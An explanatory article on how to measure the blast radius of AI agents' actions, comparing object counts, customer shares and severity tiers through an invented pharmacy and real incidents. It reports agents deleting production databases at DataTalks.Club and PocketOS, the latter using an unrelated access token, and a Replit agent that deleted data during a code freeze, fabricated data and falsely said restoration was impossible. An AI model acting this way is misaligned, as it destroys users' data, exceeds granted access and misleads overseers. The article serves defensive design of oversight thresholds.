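# Units for measuring the blast radius of an agent's actions

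## What blast radius means and what a unit for it must do

The blast radius of an action is how much the action would affect if it were wrong. The term comes from explosives, where it means the distance within which a detonation harms people and buildings. Software engineers borrowed it to describe failures. When a server crashes or someone ships a faulty change, the blast radius is the part of the system or its user base that the failure affects.

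Engineers mostly use "blast radius" for something they want to keep small. Google, in a book chapter on designing resilient systems, advises dividing a system into compartments, like those of a ship, so that damage in one does not spread to the rest. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, makes the same comparison to a ship's bulkheads. In chaos engineering, where engineers deliberately break parts of a live system to learn how it fails, O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* applies the term to the customers an experiment might hurt. *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025) defines it as the maximum impact of a system failure or faulty change, which is 20% in its example with five customers. These sources don't settle the unit, because "impact" could mean customers, machines, minutes or euros.

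The choice of unit matters more once an organisation uses agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on other systems, for example by running commands, changing records or making payments. The organisation has to decide which of an agent's actions may run unattended. It usually does this by setting a threshold, which must be expressed in some unit, and blocking, delaying or sending to a person for approval any action that exceeds it.

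*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to leave the judgement to the model. It tested 20 language models on 1,249 items, many of which changed one feature of a risky situation at a time. The models acted unsafely particularly often when the changed feature was the number of people or files the action affected, or the amount of review required before it. Removing the review made 52.3% of the previously safe cases unsafe.

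### Five actions at an online pharmacy

The company in this example is invented. It is an online pharmacy with 2,000,000 customers, 30,000 of whom are using the service at any moment. Its agent might take any of these actions:

| No. | Action | What the agent acts on | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purge expired logs | 50,000,000 log rows | No effect on anybody |
| 2 | Change a payment setting | 1 setting | The service stops for 20 minutes |
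| 3 | Export prescription records | Records of 400 people | The records go to an outside address |
| 4 | Issue wrong refunds | 3,000 refunds of €40 each | The company pays out €120,000 in error |
| 5 | Delete a storage volume | 1 volume, which holds the order database | The service stops for 6 hours |

Which of the five is the largest?

Actions 2 and 5 each touch a single object, so their size depends on whether the things that rely on that object also count. Shang and colleagues use "scale" only for what an action touches directly, and put whatever relies on it under a separate heading, "system dependency". Separating the two is sensible when building test cases, where the aim is to change one feature and hold the others constant. Blast radius has to include both, because otherwise deleting the order database would have a size of one.

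### What blast radius leaves out

An action's blast radius does not include the probability that the action is a mistake. If a nightly purge goes wrong, it reaches equally far whether it is on its first run or has run for years. Keeping the two separate is practical because an operator can often work out in advance what a command would touch, but can seldom say how likely the agent is to have chosen the wrong command. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) deliberately rate actions by impact alone. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists likelihood as a separate factor from scale, affected populations and duration.

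A formula for blast radius may contain a probability all the same. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system that checks the repairs a language model proposes for a failing web service before any of them runs. For a repair $a$ they compute

$$B(a) = \sum_{s \in N} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

where $N$ is the set of services within three dependency steps of the one under repair, $w(s)$ is the traffic of service $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the estimated probability that $s$ degrades if the repair goes ahead. This probability concerns how far the damage spreads once the agent has acted, which is a question about extent. It is hardly even a probability. Cai and colleagues compute it as the fraction of a simulated minute during which the service is markedly slower or more error-prone than before, so it behaves like a duration.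 What has to stay out of a blast radius is the chance that the action was wrong in the first place.

Severity, the harm to each person or object affected, is also a separate quantity. Shang and colleagues give the example of credentials leaked to one recipient or to a thousand, where the content is equally harmful and only the reach differs. Google similarly distinguishes, for automated changes, one server rejecting all its requests (large magnitude) from all servers rejecting some of theirs (substantial scope). The word "scale" can refer to either quantity. In the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, "scale" means the gravity of a harm and "scope" means the number of people, whereas Shang and colleagues use "scale" for the number.

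A headcount doesn't measure how severely each person was harmed. At the pharmacy, it counts each of the 400 people whose prescriptions reach a stranger the same as a customer who cannot order for 20 minutes, although the harms are very different. Some units account for severity by weighting records for their sensitivity or by converting harm into money. These units combine reach and severity, so even an exact-looking total depends on someone's judgement about how to weigh harm.

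Reversibility is the extent to which someone can restore the earlier state afterwards. The UN framework lists it separately, as irremediability. Shang and colleagues also list it separately, and point out that permanently deleting worthless cache files is irreversible but does almost no harm. The pharmacy's log purge is similar. Action 2 is nearly the opposite, because an engineer can restore the old payment setting but cannot recover the 20 minutes.

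Merging reversibility with extent can make extent stop mattering. Cai and colleagues let a repair run without review if

$$1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r) \ge 0.6$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs and $r$ is a reversibility score. They set $r$ at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and at 0.10 for restarting a service. A configuration rollback therefore never falls below 0.9 and always passes, however wide its effects, while a restart passes only if its blast radius is at most 44% of the largest. That may be a reasonable policy for repairs. But an operator who watched only the final score would not know how far any of the approved actions reached.

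Finally, security researchers often use "blast radius" to mean access: everything an agent could reach with its permissions, whatever it then does. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the set of resources that its permissions cover and whose assigned risk value fits within its remaining budget. Shi and colleagues cite work that treats blast radius as all the resources a subject can reach in a graph of permissions. Google also uses the term this way when it warns that an intruder who takes over one job can reach all the data open to other jobs in the same role.

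Access is the right measure of what a hijacked agent could do. It cannot rank the five actions in the table, because the same agent would carry out all of them with the same permissions, so each would get the same value. An agent that can read every customer's prescriptions has access to 2,000,000 people's data, but action 3 exports the records of only 400. From here on, blast radius means the extent of an action, with access as its upper limit.

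### Proxies and scales

Nobody can measure harm directly before it happens, so people use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the harm. Cai and colleagues use the traffic weight $w(s)$ as a proxy, treating a busy service as an important one. Busy services often are important, but a service that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations might receive few requests, and losing it could matter more than losing the product search. A good proxy rises and falls with the harm across the actions an agent can take, and a proxy that works well for one kind of action may be worthless for another.

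Proxies also differ in what arithmetic they allow. Money, minutes and rows are on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Cai and colleagues convert a number, $B(a)$, into an ordinal label by cutting it at the 33rd and 66th percentiles of 50 past incidents. About a third of those incidents are therefore labeled high-risk, even if all 50 were mild. An action just above the upper cutoff gets the same label as one twenty times larger, and the labels give no rule for how many medium-risk actions equal a high-risk one.

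The reverse mistake is harder to notice, because numbers between 0 and 1 look like a ratio scale even when they aren't. Muruaga's scheme gives each resource such a number, and infrastructure outside the model subtracts what the agent has used from a fixed ceiling. The subtraction makes sense only if a resource at 0.6 stands for twice the damage of one at 0.3. If someone ranked the resources from least to most worrying and spaced the values evenly, the sums could still be calculated but would mean very little.

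### Five tests for a unit

A unit used to set a threshold for an agent's actions should meet five requirements. Most units meet some of them, and whether a unit meets a given requirement is usually a matter of degree.

1. An operator can estimate it before the action runs. A database can return the number of rows that match a deletion command without deleting any. Minutes of lost service take a forecast. Cai and colleagues get theirs from a simulation that adds 8.2 seconds per action on average and assumes a complete map of which service depends on which, an assumption they admit may fail in fast-changing systems. A gap in the map makes the estimate too small, since it leaves out services that would suffer. The chaos engineers in O'Reilly's chapter ran into the same problem with experiments meant for a small percentage of users: failures cascaded to more users than planned, and the engineers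 had to stop in an emergency.

2. It grows with the harm. Of two actions, the more harmful one should get the larger value. The simulated minute is a good example of how a careful measure can fail here. An outage of 20 minutes and an outage of 6 hours would both fill the whole minute, so if actions 2 and 5 took down the same services, $B(a)$ would be equal for the two.

3. It adds up over many actions. An agent may act thousands of times in a day, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Google's remedy for automation is a change budget: once the automation has used it up, a person must extend it or decide otherwise. Such a budget needs a unit with meaningful sums. Euros qualify. Customers qualify only with some care, because two actions that each affect the same 400 people affect 400 people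 and not 800. And some combinations escape any sum. Muruaga's case is an agent that has permission to read confidential documents and permission to send outside email, and that leaks a document by doing one after the other. He handles this with a separate rule about forbidden combinations, which seems right, as no better unit would catch it.

4. It compares actions of different kinds. Without this, the pharmacy needs one threshold for deletions, another for refunds and a third for settings, and has no way to tell whether the three are equally strict. Google's pair of server failures shows how much depends on the unit. Suppose ten servers share the load equally. If one rejects everything, the service loses a tenth of its requests; if all ten reject a tenth of theirs, it loses the same tenth. Counted in requests the two failures are equal, and counted in servers the second is ten times the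 first.

5. It does not change when someone divides the same work differently. The agent could issue the 3,000 refunds one at a time or as a single batch. A limit of €1,000 per action would stop the batch of €120,000 and let through every one of the 3,000 payments of €40. Euros pass this test if somebody keeps a running total, and the number of actions fails it outright. Work can also pass from one agent to another. Muruaga therefore requires that a sub-agent start with the budget its parent has already used, so that delegation does not set the count back to zero. Data raise the same difficulty in another form, because a developer who splits one table into two may double the number of rows that a deletion touches, with no difference at all to the customers whose data they hold.

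## Counting rows, files and machines

The simplest way to measure an action's blast radius is to count the objects it changes, such as database rows, files or machines. Counts are the default because software can produce them before the action runs. A database can count the rows that match a deletion command, and most can also print a query plan, which includes an estimate of how many rows a query will involve. Many other tools offer a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description, prints a plan of everything it would create, modify or delete. Counting doesn't require anyone to judge how much the objects matter, and two engineers who run the same preview get the same number.

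Some companies set limits based on these previews. Terrakube, a platform for running Terraform, has a rule named "blast_radius" that pauses a plan for approval if it contains more than 5 deletions or has a high weighted risk score. A sample rule from Spacelift, which sells a similar platform, warns when a plan contains more than 50 changes.

### Named, changed and dependent objects

A count can refer to the objects a command names, the objects it changes, or everything that depends on those objects. The three numbers can differ by orders of magnitude.

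On 26 February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live system of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using the agent to move another website. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. The AI Incident Database lists the network, a server cluster, load balancers, a gateway machine, the database and its automated snapshots among what was deleted. AWS later found a hidden snapshot and restored the data. One table in the restored database held 1,943,200 rows, according to a retelling by BestHub, and Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* says the courses have taught over 100,000 people. The same deletion can therefore be counted as one command, at least six pieces of infrastructure,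 almost two million rows in a single table, or perhaps 100,000 people.

A preview normally gives the number of objects an action would change, but it can miss some. n1n's *Beyond Guardrails* describes an agent that deleted one test user from a database. A count of the users matching the command would have returned one. But the database had a cascade rule, which automatically deletes any rows that refer to a deleted row, and 847 rows disappeared from five related tables, including orders and audit logs. Nobody seems to have confirmed the story, but cascade rules do work like this.

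### How counts mislead

A count gives every object the same weight, even though some matter more than others. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent reportedly erased a finished season and months of work. A folder of temporary preview files could easily contain as many files as that edit.

Weights are the obvious repair. A tutorial from Open Policy Agent, a tool that checks proposed changes against written rules, gives each Terraform plan a score:

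$$\text{score} = \sum_t \left( w_t^{\text{del}}\, d_t + w_t^{\text{cre}}\, c_t + w_t^{\text{mod}}\, m_t \right)$$

Here $d_t$, $c_t$ and $m_t$ are the numbers of objects of type $t$ that the plan would delete, create and modify, and each $w_t$ is a weight. In Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, deleting an auto-scaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, has a weight of 100. In Tessl's published copy of the policy, deleting a single server has a weight of 10. A plan can run automatically if its score is below 30 and it does not change access rights, so a plan that only deletes servers can delete at most two.

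The weights distinguish a group from a single server, but someone had to choose them, so the count has lost its main advantage of needing no judgement. The weights also depend only on the type of object. A server that handles payments and a server that an engineer set up for an afternoon of testing both score 10. Modifying a group or a server scores 1, so a similar scheme would allow the pharmacy's change to its payment setting.

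Counting errors are larger for objects that contain other things. A storage volume may hold a database with millions of rows, and a cloud account may hold hundreds of volumes, but each counts as one object. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that in 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The fund would have lost everything it kept there if it hadn't had a backup with another company. On 20 May 2026, according to an update added when the article was republished that year, Google Cloud took the hosting company Railway offline by blocking one account.

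Counts also include objects that nobody needs, such as the 50,000,000 rows in the pharmacy's log purge, all of which have expired. Duplicates are harder to account for, because a full set has as many parts as the original. According to Fortune, the automation at DataTalks.Club should only have cleaned up duplicates. The intended deletion might have produced much the same count as the disastrous one.

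Finally, rows and files don't correspond to people in any fixed way. If all 100,000 DataTalks.Club learners had used the platform, the restored table would have held about 19 rows per learner. A single file can also hold many people's data. If the pharmacy's agent exports its 400 customers' prescriptions as one spreadsheet, the operator could count that as 400 records or one file.

### One volume at PocketOS

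PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's entry on the *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's database to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login credential mismatch. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. It used the token to send Railway, the database host, one request to delete one volume. The deletion took nine seconds. That volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too, so the deletion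 erased both.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars that the firms had no record of renting to them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Early coverage wrongly treated the data loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that the incident had wiped out months of data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of learning of the problem, which the chief executive confirmed. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your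 database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the customer has all its data back. A follow-up, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), says, slightly more cautiously, "apparently in full". Crane's statement is strong evidence of the recovery because he had just attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers. PocketOS's customers still had to work through a Saturday without the data before it was restored.

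Crane had good reason to think the data were gone. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletions through the company's API (the interface that programs use) were immediate and permanent. The employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the website. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

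Railway has since changed the API so that deletions wait 48 hours and customers can undo them, and it now delays deleting backups as well. It also plans to make clear how much access each token gives. Crane had complained that every token could do everything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

An accurate preview of the agent's request would have read "1 volume". It would read the same today, although the 48-hour delay has made the request far less dangerous. A more useful preview would list the live database and its backups on the volume. Even that would leave out the rental firms, because Railway could not tell from the objects on the volume who would be at a rental counter the next morning.

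### About 1,200 people at Replit

In the Replit deletion of July 2025, the count did roughly match the number of people. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it ran a database command that erased the data. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

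Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the exact figures, 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, come from text the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it. The agent is a poor source, because it had made up data and reports and wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that the restore did work. SaaStr repeated the figures after the recovery, when it could check them, so they are probably about right. No independent count seems to exist.

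Each executive had one record, so the number of records was also the number of people. Adding the company records gives about 2,400 rows, a total that mixes people and companies and so isn't a count of either.

Even a good count of deleted records is a poor measure of harm. The records were business contacts, according to a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and the executives may never have noticed the deletion. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin called the project a demo app, though he had spent about 100 hours on it. The Register mentions that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. By record count, deleting that database would have been more than three times as large as deleting the records of the 1,206 real executives.

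The Replit deletion involved over a thousand times as many objects as the one at PocketOS, but it affected the people who relied on the data much less.

### The pharmacy's actions ranked by count

| Rank | Action | Objects changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purge expired logs (action 1) | 50,000,000 rows |
| 2 | Issue wrong refunds (action 4) | 3,000 refunds |
| 3 | Export prescription records (action 3) | 400 records |
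| 4, tied | Change a payment setting (action 2) | 1 setting |
| 4, tied | Delete a storage volume (action 5) | 1 volume |

The harmless purge ranks first by object count, and the volume deletion that stops the pharmacy for six hours ties for last, so no single threshold works. A limit of 100 objects would stop the export, but it would also stop the purge every night and allow the volume deletion. To stop the volume deletion, the operator would have to require approval for every action that changes anything.

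Counting the rows inside the volume would move action 5 up the table. It would not change action 2's position, because a payment setting contains no other objects and its effects come entirely from what depends on it.

### Unusually high counts as a sign of error

The case for counts is stronger than this ranking suggests. Within one table, or for one kind of operation, the usual number of objects is often fairly stable, so an unusually high number suggests that something has gone wrong. For example, a deletion command with a missing condition matches every row in the table when the engineer meant to delete only a few. *Beyond Guardrails* describes an agent that deleted 14,000 rows across a testing and a live environment, apparently through this kind of mistake.

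This defence uses the count as evidence that the action is a mistake. Another reason for Spacelift's limit of 50 is that people miss things when they review a very large plan. Both are good reasons to watch the count, but neither makes it a measure of blast radius, which is how far the action reaches.

Counts work fairly well as an alarm at the pharmacy. Suppose the purge removes about 50 million rows every night, the agent normally issues 40 refunds a day, and a normal export covers one person. An operator who compares each count with the usual count for that kind of action would let the purge run, but would stop the batch of 3,000 refunds and the export of 400 records. The operator would still miss the change to the payment setting and the deletion of the storage volume, because one is an ordinary number of settings to change or volumes to delete.

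Terrakube's limit of five deletions would have paused the real incident at DataTalks.Club, which removed at least six pieces of infrastructure. It is less clear whether the pause would have helped. Someone who expected to delete a set of duplicates might have approved that number, and only reading the names would have revealed the mistake. Grigorev had earlier skipped this kind of check. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), he let Claude Code run a plan and then apply it without reviewing the plan himself.

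At PocketOS the count was one, so an alarm triggered by high counts would not have gone off. At Replit, 2,400 rows might be an ordinary number on a working day, but Lemkin had declared a freeze, when the normal number of changes is zero. An alarm with that baseline would have caught the deletion if it counted the rows affected, since the command that heise quotes, "npm run db:push", doesn't specify any rows.

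How useful the alarm is also depends on how rare mistakes are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions in a table over a month and 10 of them are mistakes. Six of the mistakes exceed the limit, and so do 20 of the 990 correct deletions, perhaps because of a seasonal clean-up. The probability that an alarm points to a real mistake is then

$$P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{high count}) = \frac{6}{6 + 20} \approx 23\%$$

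compared with 1% for a deletion picked at random. That is a strong signal, although a reviewer would still face 20 false alarms a month and miss four mistakes. A lower limit might catch some of those four at the price of more false alarms. If the agent deletes the right number of the wrong rows, though, no limit on the count will catch it.

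## Share of customers affected and incident severity tiers

Companies that run online services often measure an incident by the share of their customers it affects, because a count of settings or volumes leaves out the people who depend on them. They use that share to sort incidents into severity tiers such as SEV1, SEV2 and SEV3, where a lower number normally means a worse incident. The tiers come from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running.

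### What a severity tier triggers

An incident's severity tier determines how a company responds. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, defines five tiers in *Severity Levels*. A SEV-1 calls for a public notification and contact with executives, a SEV-3 for an urgent page to the team that owns the service, and a SEV-5 for a ticket. GitLab, which hosts software projects, has four tiers. According to its *Incident Management*, declaring an incident in either of the top two automatically pages an on-call engineer and blocks new deployments. Incidents in the lower two can wait for business hours.

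Engineers sometimes choose a severity tier to get the response it brings. In Google's podcast episode *Incident Response with Sarah Butt and Vrai Stacey*, Butt, who works on incident response at Salesforce, says she has declared a SEV1 to get access to more teams or to lawyers, and left any argument about the label until afterwards. She has worked at companies that had a SEV1 every week and at others that had one a quarter, so the label may describe very different incidents at different companies.

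Severity differs from priority, which is how soon someone should fix the problem. Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels* gives the example of a typo in a homepage headline, which has low severity because the site still works, though the company may want to fix it at once. A crash that affects 0.05% of users has high severity but may still have to wait. Here "severity" means the harm to each affected user, and the share of users affected matters only for priority. Most published tiers count that share as part of severity. An agent's proposed action hasn't broken anything yet, so only severity is relevant to whether it should run.

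### Four published schemes

GitLab's *Issue Triage* gives the most explicit percentages for bugs that make its service unavailable. A bug has severity 1 if it blocks the normal work of 20% or more of users and they have no workaround. It has severity 2 if those users have a reasonable workaround, or if it affects 5–20% of users and they have no workaround. Bugs that affect up to 5% of users have severity 3. Atlassian's scheme for apps and developers uses absolute numbers, and *Getting started with severity levels*, from the incident software vendor FireHydrant, uses plain descriptions.

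| Scheme | Reach that puts an incident in the top tier | Other ways into the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, availability bugs | 20% or more of users, with no workaround | Data loss that directly affects customers; a threat to a release date |
| Atlassian, apps and developers | Major impact on more than 5,000,000 users or more than 100 apps | If the numbers are unknown, an outage of a critical function for over 2 hours |
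| PagerDuty | "A large number of customers" | A long impairment that breaks a contract; a flaw that exposes customer data |
| FireHydrant | No customer can use most or all of a product | Lost or corrupted data; lost revenue |

None of the four relies on reach alone. GitLab can rate an incident severity 1 because a fifth of users can't work or because one customer lost data, so the label doesn't show how many people were affected. The workaround clause adds a judgement about how badly each user is affected, so a bug that hits everyone but has a workaround gets the same tier as one that hits 5% of users and has none.

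The cut-offs are conventions. An older GitLab guide, in a copy hosted by the software company Nexedi, set the top tier at more than 50% of users and described it as a possible "company extinction level event". GitLab now sets the cut-off at 20% for bugs and gives no percentages in its table for live incidents. Atlassian considers an outage for 20% of users very different from one for 90 or 100%, but GitLab's percentages put both in the top tier. PagerDuty deliberately kept its published definitions general and advises other companies to write specific ones, usually with a percentage of users or accounts.

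### Which customers to divide by

A percentage of users also needs a denominator, which GitLab's table doesn't specify. At the pharmacy, the change to the payment setting stops the service for the 30,000 customers who are using it. Suppose 400,000 customers, including all of those 30,000, use the checkout in a typical month. The share affected could then be any of these:

| Denominator | Customers | Share affected | Severity by GitLab's percentages |
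|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 2,000,000 | 1.5% | 3 |
| Customers who use the checkout in a month | 400,000 | 7.5% | 2 |
| Customers active now | 30,000 | 100% | 1 |

The same 20 minutes can fall into any of the top three tiers.

Dividing the number of affected customers by all customers makes an incident look smaller if the company has many dormant accounts. Dividing by the users of the affected feature avoids this, but makes the failure of a feature with 50 users look like a total outage. Dividing by the customers active during the incident shows how badly the service is working, but ignores the time of day. Atlassian asks whether an outage at 3 a.m. deserves the same tier as one at peak hours, and FireHydrant suggests that it may not. Both outages affect 100% of active customers, but the one at night affects a much smaller share of all customers.

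An operator who sets a threshold has to specify the denominator. A 5% limit would let the agent change the payment setting if the operator divides by all customers, but would block the change under the other two denominators.

With all customers as the denominator, the pharmacy's five actions rank as follows:

| Rank | Action | Customers affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tied | Change a payment setting (action 2) | 30,000 | 1.5% |
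| 1, tied | Delete a storage volume (action 5) | 30,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | Issue wrong refunds (action 4) | 3,000 | 0.15% |
| 4 | Export prescription records (action 3) | 400 | 0.02% |
| 5 | Purge expired logs (action 1) | 0 | 0% |

Ranking by share of customers affected is a clear improvement on counting objects. The harmless purge drops from first place to last, and the volume deletion rises from last to first. But the deletion ties with an outage one-eighteenth as long, because a share measured at one moment doesn't account for duration. The refunds also outrank the prescription export, even though the customers who receive refunds lose nothing.

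The export's low rank explains why companies add other criteria to their tiers. GitLab's incident table lists a confirmed data breach as an example of severity 1, regardless of how many people it affects. A threshold based only on the share of customers would have to be below 0.02% to stop the export, and at that level it would stop almost any action that affects customers.

### Large companies, small companies and large clients

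A share also doesn't show how many customers were affected. One percent is 5,000,000 people for a service with 500,000,000 users, but only two for a company with 200 customers. In a company with ten customers, a fault that blocks one of them affects 10%, enough for severity 2 by GitLab's percentages.

Absolute limits have the opposite problem. Under Atlassian's table, if the pharmacy's service failed for all 2,000,000 customers, the number of users affected would not put the incident above SEV 2. An outage affecting the 30,000 active customers would be a SEV 3. These limits may suit Atlassian, but a smaller company that copied them could never reach the top tier by number of users. Using a relative and an absolute limit together avoids both errors, and European financial law does this for the number of clients affected.

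Neither kind of limit helps when one customer matters more than the rest. GitLab's *Improve representation of urgent customer bugs* describes a severity 2 bug that seriously blocked a single large customer, and whose urgency the engineers working on it found hard to convey to colleagues. It suggests widening the definition of severity 1 or treating such a bug as an incident. One customer's account can cover thousands of employees, so counting accounts can give a very different result from counting users. GitLab's *Align infradev severity matrix definition to include Dedicated* proposes using the percentage of users for the shared service and the "tenant" (the customer organisation) for the product that gives each customer its own copy.

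A company could instead weight its customers by revenue. Large customers would then count for more, but the result would be a share of revenue, and a hospital on a cheap contract would count for little.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On the night of 18–19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and the computers that loaded it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update relied on a definition that expected 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.

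Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The true number may be higher because the estimate used only crash reports that customers had shared, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it still isn't sure how many devices were hit*. Even if Microsoft missed half of the affected devices, the share would still be below 2%.

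Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update disrupted 124 of the 499 Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, at a direct cost of $5.4 billion, or about $44 million per affected company. Parametrix monitors the status of about 6,000 technology businesses and feeds its data on past and current outages into a financial loss model.

The estimate is hard to check because Parametrix doesn't give the model's formula, and the company has a commercial interest because it sells insurance against outages. But the figure leaves out all smaller companies and all knock-on effects on other businesses, so if the model is roughly right, the total was probably higher.

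Much of the mismatch between share and loss comes from the denominator, since "all Windows machines" includes home computers that never ran CrowdStrike's software. Microsoft attributes the mismatch to the many critical services run by businesses that use CrowdStrike. About 25% of Fortune 500 companies and 100% of Fortune 500 airlines were affected.

Even the share of companies affected would have been a poor guide to the loss. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports Parametrix's loss figures of about $860 million for the six airlines and $36 million for manufacturing, a sector of 130 companies. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $6 million per manufacturer, which implies the update hit about six. The six airlines lost roughly 24 times as much as a similar number of manufacturers.

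On the day of the outage, 700 of the software companies that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption, compared with around 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier outages had produced more than 1,000 such reports. But 39% of the companies reporting an interruption this time called it critical, compared with 18% normally. Critical interruptions therefore rose fivefold, from 54 to about 270, while the total little more than doubled.

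### Forecasting a tier before an action runs

Companies assign severity tiers once an incident has begun. GitLab asks its engineers to choose one at the start from whatever information they have and adjust it as they learn more. An agent's operator needs the tier before an incident begins, when there are no error reports or complaints to base it on.

Some tiers already depend on effects that have not happened. GitLab gives a near miss the severity of the incident it would have caused. PagerDuty's SEV-3 includes a service that has lost its spare capacity and would go down if one more machine failed. Engineers can make these judgements because they have a specific event or weakness to examine. An operator judging an agent's action instead has to predict which features will fail and how many customers use them. Operators can estimate the number of customers fairly well from traffic records,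 but to predict which features will fail they need the complete dependency map that Cai and colleagues had to assume.

The size of an automated system's input can be a very bad guide to how much it will affect. Stacey, an engineer at Google, recalls on the podcast an automated tool for wiping machines that the company was taking out of service. Because of a one-line bug, the tool treated an empty list of machines as an instruction to wipe everything. It erased a large part of Google's fleet, and a team had to reinstall much of it by hand. A forecast based on the list would have been zero machines, but one based on the number of machines wiped would have overstated the effect on users, because Google had so much spare capacity that, Stacey says, hardly any of them noticed.

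PagerDuty's rule is to assume the higher tier when in doubt. This is sensible during an incident, when guessing too high only takes up some engineers' time. It works less well for an agent that acts thousands of times a day, because many ordinary changes to settings could stop the service in the worst case, and the operator would have to review nearly all of them. FireHydrant warns that people start to miss critical problems if everything is an emergency, and the same could easily happen to someone approving an agent's actions.

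### Limiting the share in advance

An operator who can't forecast the share of customers a change will affect can still limit it with a staged rollout. Engineers apply the change to a small group of customers or machines, wait to see whether problems appear, and extend it to larger groups if none do. If the stages cover 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of customers, a fault that appears during the first wait affects at most 1%, but one that doesn't appear until the second wait can affect 10%.

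CrowdStrike adopted this method after the outage. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* quotes its plan to test each update on a small group before releasing it to wider "deployment rings", with a rollback if problems appear. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* says the new process is in place. A first ring with 1% of the 8.5 million devices would have limited the crashes to 85,000, and a short wait before the next ring would have been enough to catch the fault, since the computers failed as soon as they loaded the update. Waiting helps less with faults that take longer to notice. If the pharmacy's agent introduced a small error into its tax calculations, the change might reach every customer before an accountant noticed.

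Cell-based architecture limits the share permanently. The company divides its customers among isolated copies of the service, called cells. With $n$ cells of equal size, an agent that can change $k$ of them before somebody checks the result can affect at most

$$\text{share} = \frac{k}{n}$$

of customers. If the pharmacy had 20 cells with 100,000 customers each, deleting the storage volume of one cell would affect 5% of customers, or about 1,500 of the 30,000 who are active. The operator would know this limit without a forecast.

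The limit holds only if $k$ stays small. An agent with credentials for all 20 cells could repeat the same mistake in each within seconds, so the infrastructure has to restrict it to one cell at a time and enforce the wait. The limit also doesn't cover anything the cells share. If they all use one account with a payment company, a wrong setting in that account stops payments everywhere. A large client's users may also all be in one cell, so an incident that affects only 5% of customers could affect the most important one.

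Cells and stages work best against outages, where the harm grows with the number of people cut off and engineers can stop it by reversing the change. They help much less with the prescription export. All 400 patients could belong to one cell, and an agent confined to that cell could send out the records of up to 100,000 people without exceeding a 5% limit.

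## User-minutes and error budgets

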